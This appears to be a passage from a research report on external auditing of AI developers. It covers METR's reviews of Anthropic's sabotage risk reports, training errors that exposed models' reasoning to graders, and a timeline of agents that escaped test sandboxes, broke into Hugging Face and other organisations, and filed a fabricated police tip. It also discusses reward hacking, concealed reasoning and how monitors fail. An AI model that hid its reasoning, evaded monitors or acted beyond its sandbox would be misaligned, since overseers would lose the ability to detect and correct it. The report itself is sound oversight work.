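| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, detailed logs, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Their monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027; several million dollars a year |
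| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves and short-notice inspections | The company may use every means it has to cheat | Perhaps late 2027; several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor checking the claim that no grader read a model's reasoning would have little beyond a written attestation about the training process. An AAL-2 auditor would read some of the training logs and interview engineers, which should expose careless work in the parts they sampled, but a developer could still hide a whole training run from them. An AAL-3 auditor would also have accounts of all the computing the company used, so a large undisclosed run would be hard to hide. AAL-4 adds the chip-signed statements described earlier and bounties for employees who report undeclared computing.

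Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies at the very front, which could be, for example, those that produced a system less than three months behind the best one within the past year. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, but think AAL-4 might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

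The paper's dates and costs are loose estimates, and its lists of what each level would catch are predictions, not measured detection rates. Some of its authors work for organisations that examine AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. The framework is still useful for reading an audit report, because a finding of no problems is much weaker evidence when the auditor had to assume that the company was honest.

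### METR's review of a sabotage report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In 2025 it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model might commit sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of a later model. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

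They made three general arguments: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small METR team tested this case. On August 20 Anthropic gave the team a full draft and showed which passages it planned to remove before publication. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and, with Anthropic's permission, ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model. METR also received a review of the draft by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and sample data from earlier alignment tests, which look for signs that a model is pursuing goals its developers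 did not intend.

METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions on which METR expected its own assessment to depend. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. The list included the following:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way meant to silently reduce a dangerous capability.
- The model had received no negative reward for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought.
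- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests at any point during training, and monitoring that should have detected this was running.
- METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, not a summary of it.
- Anthropic had no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the most the model could do.

A developer can leave an awkward fact out of its own report, but if someone asks about that fact directly, the developer has to disclose it, refuse to answer or give a false answer. METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees read the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

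To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not substantially conflict with the checklist. One interview is a weak check because, if 5% of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one at random would have only a 5% chance of reaching someone who knew. Interviewing twenty would raise that chance to 64%.

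METR asked for more detail about the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, training pressure on the chain of thought, and any whistleblowing. The question about training pressure led to the most important correction. Anthropic had first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

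Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic's first answer was dishonest. The follow-up question helped because it made someone go and check.

METR examined some of the evidence itself, but for other points it had to rely on Anthropic's word:

| Question | What METR had to go on | How far METR could check |
|---|---|---|
| Were the deletions small and clearly marked? | The full and edited reports | It compared them directly |
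| Could Opus 4 do long tasks? | Anthropic's tests and METR's own measurements | Partly independent |
| Did Anthropic's monitors work? | Evidence Anthropic supplied on request | METR considered its own test but did not have suitable data |
| How much more computing power went into Opus 4? | Anthropic's estimate and method | METR could not verify the figure |
| Did training put pressure on the chain of thought? | Anthropic's answer and later correction | Anthropic did the investigating |
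| Had any employee reported a breach of policy concerning sabotage risk? | Anthropic's statement that it had received no such reports | It relied on Anthropic's word |

### Deletions and disagreements

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the report and asked METR to comment publicly on the deletions. METR assessed their scope, whether the stated reasons held up, whether the deletions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR and Anthropic disagreed. The deletions were small and covered topics such as data filtering, training methods and differences between models. METR considered them reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. Readers of the public version can therefore see where text is missing and know that an outsider has read it.

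Part of the case for Opus 4 was that it did not differ dramatically from earlier models. METR pointed out that the computing estimates behind this claim had been deleted, and at its suggestion, Anthropic added a description of the evidence it had shared. The public knows what METR asked in its checklist, but Anthropic's answers remain private, so the public has to trust METR's judgment of them.

Anthropic and METR disagreed most about what Anthropic could infer from the model's reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would struggle to conceal bad motives because it would have to plan this without writing anything down. METR replied that a model might not need a plan, because it could learn through training not to mention such motives. It might also learn to recognise a test without commenting on it, which would weaken the alignment tests Anthropic relied on.

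METR also questioned Anthropic's evidence on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. During training, mentions of hacks in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as the hacks Anthropic caught in the model's code. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had not learned to hide its hacks. METR answered that the match is weak evidence because nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide them.

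The first version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but this is only modest evidence that the review process works, because Opus 4's limited abilities already made that conclusion likely. The revision about training pressure is better evidence, because it changed the record on a point that outsiders could not have checked.

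### When the conclusion is right but the evidence is poor

METR has since reviewed other Anthropic reports and disagreed with them more strongly. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

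In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported another conclusion, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed employees who used the model, but METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the survey's framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers of the published summary could not have noticed that mistake, because Anthropic made it while summarizing the answers.

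METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because by then it had its own test results and no public reports had emerged of the model automating research in any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A headline such as "outside reviewer agrees that risk is very low" would have hidden this distinction, so an examiner should give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the record offered for it.

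Even this review left some material unexamined. Anthropic's report drew on private evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says METR saw some of that evidence through other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

METR's approval is more informative because METR is willing to disagree. A reviewer that approved every report would approve sound and unsound ones alike, so its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The food plant audits came close to this, since nearly every plant passed.

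### The four-company assessment

The reviews of Anthropic's reports began with arguments that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead made its own assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

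METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards). METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one highly resistant to the companies' efforts to stop it, but METR expected this to change substantially in the coming months.

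A system card might have missed this risk because it is published with a model's release, and these agents were already in use inside the companies. METR's assessment of the companies covered a four-week period, and METR tentatively plans to repeat it in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the final report, although each could decide which of its own private information METR might include. Until it approved any such information, a company could also withdraw without METR announcing it. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing a worrying draft, the public would have read a report on the other four without knowing about the fifth. METR named the four that took part but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

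METR also held back to protect its relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. These admissions help readers judge the report, but they also suggest that its published findings were somewhat more favorable to the companies than METR's private ones.

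### Testing whether a developer's incident list is complete

An examiner can begin with the misbehaviour a developer has already recorded, but a short list may mean either a well-behaved model or poor monitoring. METR has proposed alignment assessments based on a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, according to an OpenAI footnote quoted by thezvi. METR, which investigated OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, had also asked to analyse internal incidents of that kind. To find out whether the record understates the problem, an examiner has to search for incidents independently and check how many were already on the list.

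A method that biologists use to count animals shows how this could work. Suppose a developer's monitors flagged 40 incidents in a month. Examiners search a random selection of the same activity and find 10 incidents, of which the monitors had flagged 4. The monitors therefore seem to catch about 40% of incidents, which gives an estimated total of:

40 × 10 / 4 = 100 incidents

If the monitors had flagged 9 of the 10, the estimate would be about 44. The calculation assumes that the examiners are no more likely to find incidents the monitors caught than incidents the monitors missed. In practice, examiners and monitors will both tend to miss the subtlest misbehaviour, so the true total would probably be higher. Ten incidents is also a small sample, so either estimate could be far from the true total.

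OpenAI has agreed to a narrower exercise of this kind. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It will have access to checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader scope. The results could show how well OpenAI monitors one large run, but would reveal little about what its agents do elsewhere in the company.

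### Employee-level access

METR also set out terms for such work on October 14, 2026. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication of assessments, and openness about access limits and redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

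METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can still redact customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden information.

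The restrictions could affect a safety assessment. METR asked in its 2025 checklist whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. A model could use that computation for reasoning that monitors cannot read. The answer depends partly on the model's architecture, so METR may still have to take Anthropic's word for it.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need permission to publish. The nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Their publications are subject to redactions, which they may challenge in public.

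On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, according to METR's *Updates*. The list describes both as external reviews and does not mention the embedded team, so they are not clear evidence of what employee-level access adds.

### Objections and replies

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some important things unread.

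A small team can still find serious faults if it chooses where to look. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, and together they found several new weaknesses in its monitoring of agents. But to show that there were no others, they would have had to examine all of that monitoring. Krell's objection is therefore much stronger against a finding that a company is safe than against a finding that something is wrong.

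The terms of that visit also show how a developer can limit what the public learns. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators were not allowed to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's word that the patches work.

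Developers reply that embedded evaluators could take valuable information to a rival. The details a company most wants to hide may also be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few staff may see. The worry is still reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. One was the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Supervised devices that stay on the premises, like those at OpenAI, reduce the risk of leaks without restricting what an examiner may conclude. A ban on mentioning redactions does much less for security, since METR can acknowledge that something is missing without revealing what it is.

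Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it model access and computing credits, according to its *Featured Research*. Its critical review in May suggests it will publish unwelcome findings. But the process that produced the Frontier Risk Report shows a developer can influence an examiner without paying it, because the examiner depends on the developer for future access. Brundage and colleagues would require standard contract terms to keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They would also require waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

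Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. But thezvi notes that OpenAI's November 16 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire are short pilots that give evaluators no access to the company's internal chat and limit whom they can talk to. Transluce will have six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

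Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they also know what evaluators would need to ask for. thezvi's most serious objection is that none of the four projects addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert oversight, which covers part of how OpenAI built them, but nobody in the group is assigned to compare the company's written rules with its daily practice.

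### Internal audit

An internal audit team could do some of that comparison. Its members are employees who check other teams' work and report to senior management or the board. They can read everything, including the customer data and architecture that METR may not see, and can follow a training run from beginning to end. They also know which colleague to ask. Their weakness is that the company pays them and can move them to another job.

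Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report came with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, which the company published alongside METR's. METR had already read a draft of the internal review. Reading such a review lets outside examiners start from the doubts of people who know the company well. If a comparison of the two reviews shows that outsiders with a few weeks and limited access found problems the internal team missed, the internal team probably needs more time, more skill or more freedom to criticise.

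The correction about training pressure shows how internal and outside examiners can help each other. METR could not search Anthropic's systems itself, but its question led Anthropic to search them more thoroughly than it had before. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers. An internal team is well placed to keep this record throughout the year, so that visiting examiners can spend their limited time testing it instead of compiling it.

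## Do training records match what was run?

In April and May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders had been able to read the reasoning of several models during training, despite both companies' policies against it. Customers were already using some of those models by then. Nothing the companies have published suggests that staff broke the policies on purpose, so the two cases are useful for testing how far an outsider can rely on records written by people who are honest but mistaken.

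### Why graders should not read the reasoning

Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes ten tests. The model writes in its reasoning that it cannot find the bug and will make the program print the expected answers, then does so. A grader that checks only the finished program may miss this and give a high score. The model learns to cheat, but it still says so in its reasoning, where a monitor can find it.

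If the grader also reads the reasoning, it will probably give a low score to an attempt that admits to cheating. Training then makes both the cheating and the admission less likely. But an attempt that cheats without admitting it still scores well, so the model can raise its score either by solving the problem honestly or by leaving out the admission. On a hard problem, leaving out the admission is easier.

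Developers would lose a useful tool if that happened. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o, an older model, to monitor a far more capable one during training on coding tasks. GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, even harmless-looking pressure, such as training a model to write shorter or more readable reasoning, might stop the text from reflecting what the model computes. The article also reports that OpenAI reaffirmed its commitment not to optimise reasoning directly.

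### Anthropic's errors

The first known case at Anthropic is Opus 4, where METR's questions in 2025 led the company to correct its answer about training pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes this to unclear priorities, since Anthropic had apparently not decided whether to avoid such training. By December, Anthropic (2025) had taken a firmer position, adding a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

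In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 disclosed that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, although the company had tried to avoid influencing the reasoning directly. An episode is one attempt at a task, together with its score. In all the affected episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A disproportionate number of these episodes came late in training.

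Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published two months later on April 7, reports a much larger error. The report assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company had released only to a small group of customers. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's reasoning. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, though Redwood Research later applied it to all three models.

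A program that only checks a spreadsheet's total would have ignored the reasoning and given the same score. But Anthropic says the reward code sometimes included preference models, which score an answer by predicting how much people would like it. A preference model could well give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning includes "I'll fake this result". Anthropic accepts that the error put some pressure on the reasoning but does not know whether the effect was significant.

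Anthropic's account of the error does not explain how staff found it. It describes two controls that might have found it earlier, but both could have worked perfectly without anyone learning what text the graders received. Before training, staff checked the environments (the tasks and the code that scores them) for exploitable tasks and for instructions that did not match the reward, and fixed numerous faults. During training, software monitored the episodes for misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic reward hacks, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alarm.

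Redwood Research suspects that many teams were writing environments in parallel, any team could expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking all their work. It calls this wild speculation, but the explanation fits an error confined to three kinds of task.

### OpenAI's scan of past runs

OpenAI published its own case on May 7, 2026. According to *AI News*, a post on a community site, the affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI corrected the reward code and asked Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR to review its analysis.

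According to Redwood Research, OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects when training has exposed a model's reasoning to a grader, and running it over earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes, but it is unclear whether that is 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or of one part of it.

Shortly before this disclosure, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. It had sensible reasons, since OpenAI's models wrote quite openly about their intention to misbehave and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard to protect the models' reasoning. Both observations may have been accurate, but neither showed what the graders received. Specialists with contacts inside the company drew the wrong conclusion, so a customer or regulator reading a system card would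 not have done better.

### What the companies had said beforehand

| Model | Published or private statement | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Anthropic told METR that training pressure on the reasoning was negligible | The pressure may not have been negligible |
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic had continued not to train on the reasoning | Anthropic did not list this model among those affected by the 2026 error |
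| Opus 4.6 | An error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes | A second error, which reached about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview, had affected this model too |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI reaffirmed its general commitment in research released alongside the model | A grader that could read the reasoning had scored 1.5% of episodes |

OpenAI's commitment was only a general policy. The sentence about Opus 4.6 is more troubling. It was about one model and included an admission of fault and a number, all of which would normally make a record more credible. The number may well have been accurate for the error staff knew about, but a reader would naturally have taken it for the total.

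A record of training errors should state how the developer searched for them and what the search covered. "We know of one error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes" is weak evidence that there were no others. "We searched the input of every grader and found reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes" is strong evidence, because the developer could hardly have written it truthfully if there had been a larger error. METR's assurance checklist has a similar limitation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 increased METR's confidence in the test results, but staff can only answer from what they know.

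The problem does not seem to have been that Anthropic was unwilling to correct the card. By March 6, it had revised the Opus 4.6 card on four dates, once to change a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Two other revisions followed from an improved program for detecting cheating, which found cases the original had missed. As with OpenAI's scan, these errors were found because somebody ran a better check on old results.

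### Whether the errors changed the models

Results from SHADE-Arena give some reason for concern about Anthropic's models. In this test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, against 26% for Opus 4.6. In the February card, Anthropic suggested that this tendency to leave the side task out might come from training on the reasoning of earlier models, or might arise because the models sometimes write reasoning-like text in their answers. Readers could not consider the larger error as a third explanation because Anthropic had not yet disclosed it.

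The two models differ in many other ways, so the error may not have caused the drop. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models leave more out of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He puts more weight on the rewards for answers, because the models sometimes do part of their thinking in their answers.

Anthropic had also checked whether Opus 4.6 hid information in the wording of its reasoning. Researchers trained one copy of the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts with the original reasoning and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased. The two copies scored about the same, so Opus 4.6 was probably not using a code that paraphrasing would destroy, at least in mathematics. But a model that left its motives out of its reasoning would also pass this test.

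OpenAI tested for harm more directly. It found that a grader that could read the reasoning agreed with one that could not about as often as two "blind" graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, using the kind of test that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had introduced five months earlier. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

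Finally, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the reasoning in experiments. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. His remaining concern was about effects too small or too specialised for the tests to detect. He pointed out that two blind graders with different instructions might plausibly disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could not rule out a 1% effect from reading the reasoning.

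He gives an example. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes the model mentioned that it wanted to gain power, and that the grader marked down only those episodes. As a share of all episodes this would be:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in every million

The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. Even the lower figure would mean that about 150 million tokens were under this pressure if the run contained ten trillion, as the reviewer guesses it might have. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

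OpenAI staff told him they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. He put the chance at about 3% that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying. Even then, he expects the reasoning would usually reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater loss would be evidence of the goals the model was inclined toward, and later models trained on its outputs might also fail to mention such goals.

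The most important missing fact was the scale of the reinforcement learning, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether a very weak pressure was applied over enough training to matter. The reviewer also wanted to know the average difference between the two graders' scores, as a fraction of the normal variation in reward, and he suggested new experiments on whether models stop mentioning rare bad intentions. OpenAI added answers to his most important questions before publishing, so the outside review improved the public record.

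### How many episodes an auditor would have to read

An auditor could have found Anthropic's larger error without special software, by reading episodes drawn at random from the raw records. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a sample of 50 includes at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92^50, or about 98%. The table also gives the results for the other known errors.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance of finding it in 50 episodes | Chance in 100 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
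|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 98% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 53% | 78% | about 200 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the first Opus 4.6 error) | 0.5% | 1% | about 30,000 |

A clean sample of 50 episodes would have been about 65 times more probable if no grader had seen the reasoning than if graders had seen it in 8% of episodes. It would have provided almost no evidence against an error affecting 0.01% of episodes. Redwood Research similarly thinks that 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code or reward model received would probably have exposed the 8% error, and that the smaller error would have been harder to spot.

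These figures assume that every draw is independent. Errors in code tend to affect all the episodes in some environments and none in others. This doesn't change the figures if the auditor draws episodes from the whole run, but auditors often save time by choosing a few environments and reading several episodes from each. If 8% of environments are faulty and the auditor reads ten episodes from each of five environments, the 50 episodes amount to only five independent draws. The chance of finding the error falls to 1 − 0.92^5, or 34%.

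Clustered errors can also be easier to find if an auditor knows where to look. Suppose an error affects 0.01% of all episodes, and all the affected episodes fall in the last 1% of the run. The error then affects 1% of the episodes in that part, so reading 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding it. An auditor sampling from the whole run would have to read 30,000 episodes for the same chance. Redwood Research suggests focusing some of the auditing on parts of training with an unusually large influence on the finished model, such as the end.

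The log must also contain the grader's input. If that input is missing for half of the affected episodes, the share of episodes that show the error falls from 8% to 4%, and the chance of finding it by reading 50 episodes falls to 87%. If the log stores only the model's reasoning and the final score, the auditor cannot find the error, however many episodes they read.

If a log is incomplete, an engineer can test whether the reward code received the model's reasoning by taking a finished episode, changing only the reasoning and scoring it again. For example, the engineer could leave a model's spreadsheet untouched but replace its reasoning with a confession that it made up the figures. If the score drops from 9 to 3, the reward code must have received the confession. Redwood Research proposes running this test automatically on random episodes. Some graders give slightly different scores each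 time, so the test can detect only differences larger than that variation. It would also miss a grader that received the reasoning but ignored it.

This works only if the auditor knows that graders should not see the reasoning. An auditor who opens 50 raw episodes to check for reward hacks may see the reasoning in the grader's input each time it appears and think it belongs there. If the auditor has only a 30% chance of knowing the rule, the overall chance of finding the 8% error is 0.3 × 0.98, or about 30%, and reading more episodes will barely raise it. Redwood Research's own estimate applies only if someone has told the inspector about this objective, and Redwood thinks miscommunication may have been a continuing problem at Anthropic.

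### What would have caught the errors

The cases give the most support to process control. The companies had a rule but apparently no measurement at the step where someone could break it, and OpenAI found its errors once it had built one. Redwood Research estimates that one person could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that one or two people could have set up a fairly reliable check on new environments in about two weeks. These are guesses from outside, but even ten times as much work would be trivial for a frontier developer. A control plan is still limited by the list of hazards it starts from. Anthropic had a serious review of its environments and did not catch this hazard.

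The Opus 4.6 card gives sceptics of paperwork a good example of a credible statement that did not match practice. But decoupling, the usual explanation for such gaps, fits poorly here, because nobody saved time or won customers by showing reasoning to graders, and both developers published the embarrassing facts. A milder form of decoupling may have occurred at Anthropic. Redwood Research notes that the company did not rely much on readable reasoning in its case for safety and so did not make protecting it a top priority. Staff therefore had less reason to check that the rule was being followed.

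The proposal for tamper-evident logs would have helped through its requirement to store each grader's exact input. Tamper evidence alone would have made no difference, since nobody is known to have altered anything. OpenAI could scan its past runs only because it still had enough information about them. A developer that deletes this information after each release cannot scan its past runs again when it thinks of a new question.

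Outside examiners have a mixed record. METR's questioning led to the correction about Opus 4, and Redwood's review made OpenAI's disclosure more informative. But OpenAI's own software found the later errors in its models, and an examiner who had asked Anthropic about Opus 4.6 in February would presumably have been given the same figure that appears in the system card. To do better, the examiner would have needed to ask for the grader inputs as well as the answer, and choose which of those inputs to read.

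## Are deployment logs complete, and read in time?

Staff can take their time searching the records of a finished training run. A deployment log has to be complete, and someone has to read it quickly, because an agent that breaks into another company's servers does damage while its log sits unread.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of such incidents in 2026. METR had already collected 44 examples of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, such as escaping from a test, inventing results or doing what a user did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents below happened in tests and internal use, mostly without the safeguards that protect customers. They show how well developers keep and read agents' logs in those settings, but not for products on sale.

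### From the event to the disclosure

The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, began during a routine test of OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. On July 8, some of the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

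Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and had found the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that the two cases were probably connected, and made the matter public a day later.

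That announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had breached three organisations while trying to retrieve a hidden piece of text in a simulated network. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open without either company knowing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

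On July 18 another Anthropic agent used a public website to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Police learned where the tip came from on October 7, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting.

| Incident | Event | Developer finds it | Developer tells the victim | Public disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
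|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | same day |
| Three organisations (earliest case) | April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | by September 9 | September 9 | 6 to 8 months | at most 39 days |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | 72 days | 9 days |

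The 72-day figure depends on a discovery date that the police gave. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also dates the discovery to late September, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers wrongly submitted forms as one of four kinds of misbehaviour, but gives few details of each case to protect the organisations involved. Geo News also reports that OpenAI apologised in September for an agent hacking an Australian health data portal.

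Most of the delay came before discovery. The developers had stored transcripts of their agents' actions, which they later used to reconstruct the break-ins, but nobody read the relevant ones for weeks or months. The July 19 alert at OpenAI concerned the agents' actions against OpenAI itself, not the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic began looking because of a competitor's announcement.

Victims did not reliably detect these incidents either. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed theirs. The police website's filter marked the false tip as spam, which kept it from investigators but did not reveal its source. Government testers caught other cases during safety testing in Britain, where models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models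 hacking during testing* (2026).

### Warnings that staff read

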